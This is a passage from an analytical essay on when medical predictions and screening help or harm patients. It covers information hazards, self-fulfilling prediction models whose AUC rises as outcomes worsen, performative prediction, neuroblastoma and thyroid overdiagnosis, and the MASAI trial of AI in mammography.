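| | The neighbour has no forecast | The neighbour has the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer has no forecast | 7.07 | 3.54 |
| The farmer has the forecast | 8.54 | 5 |

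The farmer does better with the forecast whatever the neighbour does. If both get the forecast for this reason, each ends up with 5 instead of the 7.07 each would have if neither got it. People may therefore find it hard not to seek a finding, even when they would all be better off without it.

The forecast does no harm if the farmers sign a sharing agreement before it arrives, and it may do good if they can act on it. If the farmer with the failing crop has time to replant, and replanting brings in more than about 17, the forecast leaves both farmers better off on average even without any sharing. Hirshleifer likewise noted that better production decisions could offset the loss of insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* combines the two effects in one model and works out when public information does more harm than good, even if it is free and precise.

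Later economists have found that the value of public information depends on the setting. In *The Value of Public Information in a Cournot Duopoly*, Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002) cite a proof that this value is negative in certain economies where people share risks. But in their own model, where two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, they easily found industries where it was positive for the firms.

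An AI system that accurately predicted serious illness could have the same effect as the farmers' forecast. People predicted to stay healthy would have less reason to buy private health insurance, and insurers would charge those predicted to become ill close to the full cost of their care. If doctors could prevent the illness, the prediction might still be worth having, just as the forecast is when there is time to replant.

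### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogues many ways in which true information can do harm. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers deliberate misuse, such as building a weapon from published instructions, but many of his examples involve no bad intentions.

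One type, the *unveiling hazard*, extends Hirshleifer's point from markets to politics. People support some policies partly because they don't know their own futures. Bostrom suggests that wealthy people might care less about welfare programmes if they knew that they, their children and their grandchildren would never need one.

In another example, hundreds of people are driving to a music festival and reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver has a vague memory of the way that is right two times out of three. If the first two cars turn the same way, the third driver sensibly trusts them over a single memory, and so does everyone behind. There is a 1 in 9 chance that the first two are both wrong, in which case everyone gets lost and the organisers cancel the festival. In thick fog, drivers could not see the cars ahead, so each would rely on memory. About two-thirds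 would arrive, the festival would start, and the others could follow the music. The drivers all want the same thing and what they see is true, but when they copy each other, the later drivers' memories go unused. Bostrom mentions a suggestion that such copying helps explain fads in medical practice.

Bostrom listed possible harms without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of information. The list therefore shows that true information can do harm in many ways, but it gives no general reason for secrecy. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. Where the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to provide more. Trying to suppress information can also backfire by drawing attention to it.

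### What ignorance costs, and who decides

A decision not to look for disease also leads to preventable deaths. *Risk factors for low‐risk prostate cancer* reports that, for every 1,000 men, repeated PSA screening leads to 35 to 60 extra diagnoses and prevents three deaths from prostate cancer over 16 years, or roughly 12 to 20 extra diagnoses for each death prevented.

The figures for breast cancer are less settled. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the reduction in breast cancer deaths from organised screening at about 20% to 30%, and cites estimates of overdiagnosis ranging from about 10% of detected cancers to more than half. Welch and Black's draft summary for patients describes 1,000 women who have a mammogram every year for ten years from age 50. One avoids dying of breast cancer, and two to ten have treatment they did not need.

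Some doctors reject this way of counting. Piessens and colleagues describe health professionals who regard overdiagnosis as an academic idea that does not match what women mean by harm. Others consider any information about a person's health valuable in itself, or think that a harmless cancer may be a useful warning that the person is prone to the disease. A patient could reasonably want to know for either reason. But few patients have heard of overdiagnosis, which makes it difficult to find out what they want. Welch and Black argue that researchers must explain the trade-off before asking patients about it.

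Welch and Black think two people with the same risk could reasonably make different choices about screening. A patient who understands the odds can turn down a test, but a company that sets its AI system to ignore growths below a certain size decides for every patient, including those who would have wanted to know. A hospital or insurer might also prefer a high threshold because it saves money. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He also sketches two opposite responses to information hazards without choosing between them. One would give outsiders a say in which knowledge to pursue, because scholars tend to favour their own fields. The other would keep inquiry free, because attempts to restrict it are dangerous too.

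Withholding a finding is harder to justify than not looking for it. If nobody scans a patient's kidney, neither the doctor nor the patient knows whether it has a growth. If an AI system detects one and the hospital hides it, the hospital knows something about the patient's body that the patient does not, and the patient may never trust the hospital again if the growth turns out to be deadly. A hospital could partly address this by publishing its threshold for reporting growths and letting patients ask for a fuller report before the scan. It would still need evidence to choose the threshold, and Welch and Black propose randomised trials to test whether higher thresholds reduce overdiagnosis.

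## The view that a prediction must be judged together with the response to it

Some researchers would correct how people respond to findings, and others would look for fewer findings. A third group, mostly statisticians and computer scientists, holds that a prediction and the response to it must be judged together, because the same prediction can save lives or lead to deaths, depending on the rule for acting on it. They also point out that acting on a prediction changes the outcomes researchers later use to check it, so a harmful combination of prediction and response can look like a success.

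### How a harmful rule can raise a model's score

Suppose a hospital treats two groups of 100 patients with the same disease. Sixty patients survive in group A and 40 in group B. A model that predicts survival from group membership ranks everyone in group A above everyone in group B.

Researchers often score such a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks people who will have an outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who were in group A and the share of deaths that were in group B. Here both shares are 60%, so the AUC is 0.60.

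The hospital then reserves the treatment for patients with the better forecast. Nothing changes for group A, but only 20 patients in group B now survive, so 20 more people die. Group A has 60 of the 80 survivors (75%) and group B has 80 of the 120 deaths (67%), so the AUC rises to about 0.71. Anyone who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

The hospital gave the treatment to the patients most likely to do well, who may not gain the most from it. If 55 people in group A would survive without treatment, the treatment saves five lives in group A and 20 in group B.

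| Who gets the treatment | Survivors in group A | Survivors in group B | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Only group A | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |
| Only group B | 55 | 40 | 95 | 0.58 |
| Nobody | 55 | 20 | 75 | 0.69 |

If the hospital could treat only 100 people, choosing group B would save 15 more lives than choosing group A, but it would also give the model its lowest score in the table.

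### When a model is both harmful and self-fulfilling

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens. In their setup, a model uses one yes-or-no feature of a patient to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Before the model arrived, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Now they treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. If the outcome is a good one, such as surviving a year, the treatment goes to patients with the best prospects. If it is a bad one, such as a heart attack, the treatment goes to those at highest risk.

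"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" calls a model and its threshold *self-fulfilling* if the model's AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use them to decide treatment. It calls the model *harmful* for a group if that group's outcomes get worse after the change.

Their example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a medical centre decides to give it only to the patients a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore keeps treating people who gain nothing and stops treating people who would have lived longer with treatment. The second group already had the worse forecast, so their earlier deaths make the model look better.

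A model in this setup is harmful exactly when the new rule takes a treatment away from a group that benefits from it, or gives it to a group that it harms. The model is certain to be self-fulfilling if the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups. Both conditions hold when doctors used to give everyone a helpful treatment and now reserve it for patients with good prospects. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past patients, so a high score in testing does not rule out harm.

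Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC rises if the gap between the groups widens and falls if it narrows. Whether a rise or a fall is good depends on what doctors did before.

| Before the model | With the model, doctors treat | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only patients with good prospects | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Nobody treated | Only patients with good prospects | Beneficial | Harmful |
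| Everyone treated | Only patients at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Nobody treated | Only patients at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

A falling AUC can therefore be a sign of success. Suppose the hospital had treated nobody in group B, and then used the model to find those patients and treat them. Survival in the group would rise from 20 to 40, while the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. A manager who watched only the AUC might switch the model off.

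To see whether such cases need unusual numbers, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the results for many combinations of assumptions, which they list in the paper's preprint. The feature multiplied the odds of the outcome by between 1.1 and 2.5, the treatment multiplied or divided them by up to 2.5, and either 20% or 50% of patients had the feature. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared at ordinary treatment effects, even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. For some of these models, the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The calculations show that the problem can arise under ordinary conditions, but they used no patient data, so they don't show how often it does.

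It is hard to find out how often a prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts, because withholding a treatment also hides what the treatment would have done. The best evidence concerns forecasts by doctors. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,391 people who were in a coma after resuscitation, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. A panel of 38 experts reviewed those deaths and believed that 913 of the patients (64%) had had some chance of recovery. This is an opinion, since nobody could observe whether they would have recovered, and the chance may have been small. Even so, an AI system trained on such records would learn that patients like these die, but not that some of them died because doctors expected them to.

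A model could make its own training data worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses a machine that oxygenates the blood to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the model puts certain transplant patients in that group, fewer of them survive because they don't get the machine. Nobody would notice if the machine improved enough to save them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

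### Calibration before and after

The AUC misses the change in the two-group example because it depends only on the ranking of patients, but a calibration check would detect it. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens, so 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival should survive. The model forecast 40% survival for group B, but only 20% survived once the hospital withheld the treatment.

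But calibration fails in the same way when using a model helps patients. If doctors treat the patients at highest risk and prevent their heart attacks, the predicted risks turn out too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past patients stays calibrated in use only if, for every group, either treatment stays the same or the change makes no difference to the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions.

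That conclusion is a little too strong. In the radiotherapy example, treatment has no effect on survival for people with slow-growing tumours. If the centre stopped treating them but kept treating everyone else, survival would not change in either group and the model would stay calibrated. The patients with slow-growing tumours would still be better off, because they would avoid the side effects. The theorem shows only that the predicted outcome has not changed, and overtreatment often worsens other outcomes.

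Some psychiatrists think this criticism goes too far. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reject the claim that any model that ignores cause and effect is futile at best and harmful at worst. They argue that a prediction model is meant to estimate a person's chance of an outcome, which is possible without knowing what an intervention would do. This is a fair defence of a forecast that tells a patient what to expect, but it is weaker when a hospital uses a threshold on the forecast to decide whom to treat, because the hospital is then relying on a belief about cause and effect, whether or not anyone has tested it.

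### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the predicted outcome. For example, when a bank charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it expects a default, the higher rate makes default more likely. A performative prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when police go to an area where crime is forecast and their presence deters it.

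Machine learning normally assumes that a model's outputs do not affect the data. In this theory, each model has its own distribution of people and outcomes, *D*(*θ*), where *θ* stands for the model's settings. The *performative risk* is the model's average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here *Z* is a person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the error the model makes on that person. The settings appear twice because the model both forecasts the outcomes and influences them.

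A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that results from its use. Retraining a stable model on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model can have one property without the other, and neither guarantees a good result for the people it affects.

The two-group example shows the problem with stability. Suppose the hospital notices that survival in group B is below the forecast and retrains the model. The new model forecasts 60% for group A and 20% for group B. The hospital keeps withholding treatment from group B, and 20% survive again. The model is now calibrated and stable, with an AUC of 0.71, and further retraining will not change it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a model that hospitals introduce once and never update. Perdomo and colleagues' theory shows that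 updating a model, the usual remedy when predictions drift, can make the harm permanent.

Choosing the model with the lowest error can be worse still. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the two kinds of model differ, and their formulas also apply to a bank. Suppose 60% of one group of borrowers and 40% of another would repay if the bank's forecasts had no effect. Suppose also that each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50% raises or lowers the repayment rate by a quarter of a point. The table shows the group with the 40% rate.

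| Model | Forecast repayment | Actual repayment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 40% | 37.5% | 0.235 |
| Performatively stable | 36.7% | 36.7% | 0.232 |
| Performatively optimal | 30% | 35% | 0.230 |

The "optimal" model's forecast is five points too pessimistic, yet its average error is the lowest because it pushes the weaker group further towards default, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. The stronger group repays more often by the same amount, so total defaults stay the same, but the gap between the groups widens from 20 points to 30. To avoid this, a bank could include repayment itself in the model's objective.

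It is also hard to judge from the theory whether anyone should have used the model in the first place. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) point out in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that the original framework compares only models that are in use. It leaves out the case in which nobody uses one, which is the case that matters for deciding whether the response to a prediction did harm.

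For much of the twentieth century, economists worried that performative events, which are influenced by predictions about them, could not be predicted at all. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simple example of the problem. If officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the wave, then every forecast is wrong, because officials prevent the wave when the forecast is high and let it happen when the forecast is low.

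In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always produce calibrated predictions by randomising, however people react. But he shows that such predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the Covid-19 case, a forecaster could randomly publish figures just above or just below 50%. Waves would follow about half the time, as forecast, but the forecasts would be worthless.

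A better solution is to forecast the outcome of each possible response, such as a wave without distancing and no wave with it. This forecast is correct whatever officials do, and it gives them the information they need. *From algorithms to action* applies the same reasoning to cancer. It explains that an ordinary model estimates a patient's chances on the assumption that doctors will keep making the same decisions as before. A forecast that gave group B a 40% chance of survival with treatment and 20% without it would have given the hospital a reason not to adopt its new rule.

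Such forecasts are harder to make. A hospital that has treated everyone has no record of what happens to untreated patients, so it would need a randomised trial, or data from places where doctors treated similar patients differently. Acting on predictions can also make later learning harder. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

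### When more capacity is worth more than better prediction

If the value of a prediction depends on the response to it, an institution with money to spend should ask whether to improve its predictions or its response capacity, the number of findings it can properly handle in a given time.

In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) studied this choice using records of 274,515 jobseekers in Germany, where 15% of unemployment spells last more than a year. They trained a model to predict how long each newly registered person would stay unemployed, so that an employment office could look more closely at those at highest risk. They measured the system's value as the share of the long-term unemployed the office would identify.

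The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. If the office could look at 10% of jobseekers, it would find 28% of the long-term unemployed. If it could look at 25%, it would find 56%, and to find three-quarters it would have to look at about 40%.

To compare the two ways of improving this, the researchers used the *prediction-access ratio*:

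prediction-access ratio = (gain from expanding capacity) ÷ (gain from improving prediction)

The ratio in the German study divides the extra share of long-term unemployed people found when the office looks at another 10% of jobseekers by the extra share found when the model explains another 10% of the variation. A ratio of 2 means the extra capacity is worth buying unless it costs more than twice as much as the better model. For the trained model, the ratio was generally above 1, and it was highest when the office could look at very few people. In the researchers' theoretical model, better prediction has the largest effect when a system explains almost none of the variation or almost all of it.

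A decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper found between 1% and 8% fewer of the people at risk than the complex model did. An office could make up the difference by looking at somewhat more people, and its caseworkers could understand why the tree had flagged someone.

*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) compares the benefit of helping more people with the benefit of better predicting who would gain most from help. In the simplest version, the ratio of the first to the second is roughly the correlation between predicted and actual benefit, divided by the share of people who can get help. If the correlation is 0.1 and there is enough help for 2% of people, the ratio is 5, so helping one more person in every hundred does about five times as much good as raising the correlation by 0.01.

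Some programmes may hardly need individual predictions. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites a study of early warning systems in Wisconsin schools, which found that the systems could deliver much of their value without predicting each pupil's risk. Accurate predictions can also leave out factors that determine how much a programme helps. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, describe a school that uses a model to choose which pupils get help with a final exam. Even if the model correctly predicts which pupils would pass only with help, some of them may turn it down, and others may gain little from passing.

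These results do not carry over directly to overdiagnosis, because more capacity is useful only if the response does good on average. The German study assumes that looking at someone who turns out not to need help does no harm, and Perdomo says that his results do not apply where an intervention can injure people, as with invasive medical exams. In the earlier example of 200 people with mostly harmless growths, more surgeons would have let the hospital do more damage, though more capacity to watch patients would have helped.

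### What evaluations of medical AI leave out

Evaluations of medical AI rarely check what happens to patients. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, argue that developers focus on diagnosis and prognosis and neglect treatment, which is the purpose of medicine. They started from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models. Only 789 were even nominally about treatment, and 702 of those took guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable treatment benchmarks based on real patients' outcomes.

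Agreement with experts is a poor measure of accuracy. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, uses GPT-4.1 to grade answers to health questions, and OpenAI reported that the model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid looked at 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether an answer was factually accurate. All three agreed in 66% of cases. If they were right in those cases, GPT-4.1's accuracy as a grader could be anywhere from 66% to 100%, depending on who was right in the rest.

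An answer can also follow the guidelines and still prolong a prescribing cascade. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs. One of her heart drugs had caused the swelling, and a second drug, which she took to treat the swelling, had worsened her low potassium. Her doctor stopped the first drug, cut the dose of the second and treated her successfully. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that bases its answers on medical literature and guidelines, recommended a higher dose of the second drug. This is a single case, chosen to make a point, but it shows why a benchmark that scored answers against guidelines could miss the problem.

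Kaul and Khurshid recommend training medical AI on long-term patient records and testing whether it can predict the results of completed randomised trials. They accept that most records are not ready for this and that trials have flaws too, so they expect the change to take years. A model that passed this test would have learned something about treatments, but doctors might still respond badly to its predictions. Finding out whether they do requires comparing patients whose doctors have access to the model with patients whose doctors don't.

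### Whether developers can be responsible for the response

A developer might object that evaluating the response to a prediction is someone else's job. A company that sells an accurate model does not choose the treatment threshold or see the patients, and it cannot make anyone follow the model's advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) mentions a large pilot study in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended job programmes for unemployed people. Kaul and Khurshid partly agree with the objection. For software that summarises patients' conversations, they say that researchers who study how hospitals use it, rather than the people who write the algorithms, should link technical scores to clinical results.

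The objection is right about responses a developer could not have expected. If a hospital buys a model for planning staff rotas and uses it to ration radiotherapy, the hospital is to blame. But many responses are easy to foresee, and some are what the model is sold for. A company that markets a survival model for deciding who gets a treatment knows that some patients will go without treatment because of it. Upjohn did not prescribe Orinase, but few people would say it had no responsibility for the drug's effect on patients.

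Developers also know things about their models that their customers do not. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that many public bodies have to buy models because they lack the data or staff to build their own, and that a vendor's performance figures often don't predict how well a model will work in a new place. The developer of a medical model can at least say which treatments the patients in the training data received. Without that information, a hospital cannot tell whether a forecast of 40% survival means with treatment or without it.

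The hospital sets the threshold and holds the records of what happened next, so it has to check whether patients did better. Regulators could require both sides to meet their responsibilities. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, and a hospital that followed it could report the rise from 0.60 to 0.71 as an improvement.

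## Whether finding more disease makes people healthier

If accurate findings help whenever people respond well to them, a programme that finds more disease should make people healthier, at least once doctors have learned how to respond. If Welch is right that doctors would do better not to find some cancers, such a programme will often do harm even when everyone means well. Researchers who judge a prediction together with the response to it expect the answer to vary from case to case. Two efforts to find real disease, one in infants and one in the thyroid, provide evidence from before AI was used in screening.

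### Infant screening for neuroblastoma

Neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve tissue, is the most common solid tumour of childhood outside the brain. It looked ideal for screening. Woods (2021), in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*, explains that about 90% of children with symptoms have raised levels of certain chemicals in their urine, and that doctors cure about 90% of children who develop symptoms before 18 months of age. Older children used to do much worse, so a urine test in infancy might catch the deadly tumours while doctors could still cure them.

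Kyoto began testing infants for neuroblastoma in 1973, and Japan extended the programme to the whole country in the mid-1980s. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) cites a 1984 report that the survival rate of Kyoto's patients rose from 17.1% before screening to 72.2% after it. By 2001 about 90% of families took part.

But a survival rate also rises when a programme adds harmless cases to the count, so it cannot show whether fewer children die. Ioka, Inoue and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma*, used Osaka's cancer registry to count cases and deaths among all children there.

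| Years | Screening in Osaka | New cases per million children under 1 | Deaths per million children under 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1979 | None | 27.7 | 4.0 |
| 1990–1994 | Most infants | 220.6 | 4.6 |
| 2000–2004 | Most infants until the programme ended | 139.3 | 2.7 |
| 2005–2009 | None | 27.5 | 2.7 |

Diagnoses in infants rose about eightfold and then returned almost exactly to their original level. Illness and deaths among older children did not rise after screening ended, which suggests that the extra tumours were not dangerous. Deaths fell over the whole period, probably because treatment improved. Five-year survival among children diagnosed between the ages of 2 and 14, whose cancers the infant test had not caught, rose from about 16% to 77%.

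Comparing one period with another is risky when treatment is changing, so researchers in Quebec and Germany compared children in screened regions with children of the same age elsewhere. Neither study was randomised. Woods says a randomised trial in Quebec would have been difficult because the province had to advertise the test and the two groups would have overlapped. The Quebec researchers offered the test to nearly half a million infants and used areas with 2.4 million births for comparison. *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002) describes the German study, which offered a test to about 2.6 million children in six states and used the other ten states as controls. The German researchers tested children at one year because the earlier programmes might have tested too early.

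| | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Age at test | 3 weeks and 6 months | About 1 year |
| Cases with screening | 118 | 13.4 per 100,000 births |
| Cases expected, or in the control area | 54.5 | 9.3 per 100,000 births |
| Deaths with screening | 4.8 per 100,000 children | 3.5 per 100,000 births |
| Deaths in the control areas | 3.3 to 5.3 per 100,000 children | 3.8 per 100,000 births |

The German case figures come from *Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age* (Berthold, Spix and colleagues, 2021), which reported the final results 20 years after the programme ended. All the extra cases were in the earlier stages, and screening did not reduce the number of children with stage 4 cancer, which has spread furthest.

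Both programmes also raised many false alarms. The US National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)* reports that only 52% of the Quebec children with a positive result had the cancer, and 8.4% of the German ones. Many of the tumours that the tests correctly detected were harmless. Schilling and colleagues estimated that screening overdiagnosed about seven children in every 100,000. They screened about 1.48 million children, so roughly 103 of the 149 whose cancer the test detected were overdiagnosed.

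Three of those 149 children died, all from complications of treatment, according to Science News' *No benefit from screening*. Nobody can say whether their tumours were harmless, but the National Cancer Institute lists death from treatment complications among the harms of overdiagnosis in these programmes, along with unnecessary procedures and distress.

Woods gives several reasons why early detection did not save lives. Most of the tumours that screening found would have shrunk on their own or responded later to surgery and mild chemotherapy. The deadly ones often do not release the chemicals that the test measures, or they grow too fast for a single test to catch, or they resist treatment even when small.

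Watching small tumours instead of operating would have spared some infants surgery, since doctors in one study left such tumours untreated and some regressed. But even if doctors had avoided all unnecessary treatment, the children would have been only about as well off as if nobody had tested them, and they would still have had the worry and repeated check-ups. The people who preferred not to test were therefore right in this case. The free-information theorem allows for testing to bring no benefit, because information has no value if it never leads to a better action.

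Some of the Japanese evidence did suggest that screening saved lives. Katanoda describes a government-funded comparison in which children who took part in screening had a 72% lower death rate from neuroblastoma than those who did not. But only about 10% of children missed the test, and their families may have differed in ways that raised the children's risk of dying from any cause. The researchers wanted to check this by comparing deaths from all causes, but the health ministry refused them access to the death certificates. In August 2003, a committee recommended halting the programme. National figures up to 2014, summarised by the National Cancer Institute, show no substantial change in deaths afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with a 72% benefit.

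### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

The South Korean government launched national cancer screening in 1999 without including the thyroid, but clinics offered cheap ultrasound scans of the neck as well, according to *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*. Autopsy studies had already shown how common small, harmless thyroid cancers are, and Korean doctors began to find them in living people.

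*Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* reports that new cases rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012. Rates for the later years are higher in the insurance records described in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, rising from 46.6 in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012 and then falling to 63.5 by 2015. Deaths from the disease stayed much the same throughout.

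Korea had no control group, so something other than scanning could have caused the rise, but two patterns make that unlikely. *A decade of thyroidology* summarises work by Ahn and colleagues, who found more thyroid cancer in regions of the country with more thyroid screening. Richer Koreans also had more screening, more diagnoses and more complications from surgery, but poorer Koreans had a higher death rate from thyroid cancer. With lung cancer and stroke, richer people had both fewer cases and fewer deaths. The extra thyroid cancer diagnoses among richer people are therefore more likely to have come from ultrasound scans than from wealth causing the disease while protecting people from dying of it.

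The harm came mainly from surgery. A thyroid operation can damage the nerves that control the voice or the small glands that regulate calcium, and a patient who loses the whole thyroid needs replacement hormone for life. Diagnoses and surgical complications both fell after 2012, most of all among people with high incomes. The income study links the fall to public concern about overdiagnosis. But the registry figures show diagnoses falling from 2012, two years before the national debate began, so the debate cannot have started the decline, although it may have sped it up.

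The retreat may have done some harm. In the study of thyroid cancer deaths between 2005 and 2018, which covered 434,228 patients, mortality was lowest in 2013 and then rose significantly until 2018. The increase was clearest in patients who had their whole thyroid removed and in those who had no thyroid surgery. One possible explanation raised in the study is that doctors had begun to overlook high-risk patients.

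That is possible, but the death rate among patients can also rise because doctors stop diagnosing people whose cancer would never have killed them. If ten patients in 1,000 die, the rate is 1%. If doctors then leave 500 harmless cancers undiagnosed and the same ten people die, the rate is 2%. Survival statistics have the same flaw, since diagnosing more harmless cancers makes survival look better. Deaths per head of population avoid this problem. They were flat up to 2015, but the years after that matter most for this concern.

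### Bowel screening, which did save lives

Despite these cases, some screening does work, and bowel cancer is the best example. Many countries invite adults to take a faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which detects traces of blood in the stool, and offer a colonoscopy to anyone who tests positive. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and can remove any growths on the spot. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) notes that organised programmes of this kind have consistently reduced new cases of bowel cancer and deaths from it.

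Bowel screening is different because it reduces the number of new cancers, whereas neuroblastoma screening in Quebec roughly doubled the number of diagnoses and prevented no detectable deaths. In bowel screening, doctors remove growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer, and most bowel cancers develop slowly enough for an occasional test to catch them at this stage. Removing a small adenoma is also much less drastic than removing a thyroid, so it can be worth removing many harmless growths for each cancer prevented.

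Whether finding disease helps therefore depends heavily on the disease. When an AI system makes an existing screening programme more sensitive, the narrower question is whether finding the extra cases helps. As with the new scanner in the earlier example, these cases may be milder than the ones doctors already found, so the programme could save lives on average even if finding the mildest cases does more harm than good.

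### The MASAI trial of AI in breast screening

The best evidence on AI screening comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system gave most mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images with higher scores.

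*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one, or within two years. Interval cancers matter because they tend to be more aggressive and screening did not catch them.

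| | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Invasive | 270 | 217 |
| In situ | 68 | 45 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

By the usual standards this is an excellent result. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. They called back 83 more women for further tests, but extra cancers account for 76 of the 83, so false alarms would not explain any harm from AI screening here.

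The radiologists were partly responsible for the low rate of false alarms. The researchers told them to call back every woman whose score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the system had obviously raised a false alarm, and the radiologists called back only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues see this as a sign of how much the low rate depended on radiologists making the final decision. A hospital that used the same software but followed its scores more closely might get different results.

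The result for interval cancers is less certain than some of the coverage suggested. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) described AI as reducing later diagnoses by 12%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

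### What MASAI cannot show

Counting cancers found at screening and those found later, the AI group had 420 and the control group had 355. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up later, so 65 more women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer.

As in the Mayo Clinic's lung screening trial, the excess may include both cancers found early and cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many of each there are.

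Comparing invasive with in situ cancers gives a hint of whether the extra detections helped. With AI, radiologists found 53 more invasive cancers at screening, and doctors diagnosed 14 fewer between screenings. Radiologists also found 23 more in situ cancers, but the number diagnosed between screenings did not fall. Subtracting the invasive interval cancers from the total leaves seven in situ ones in the AI group and four in the control group. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* gives almost the same sensitivity for in situ cancer with AI (90.7%) as without it (91.8%). These numbers are tiny, and in situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, so few would have been diagnosed between screenings in any case. Still, one would expect overdiagnosis to appear among in situ cancers.

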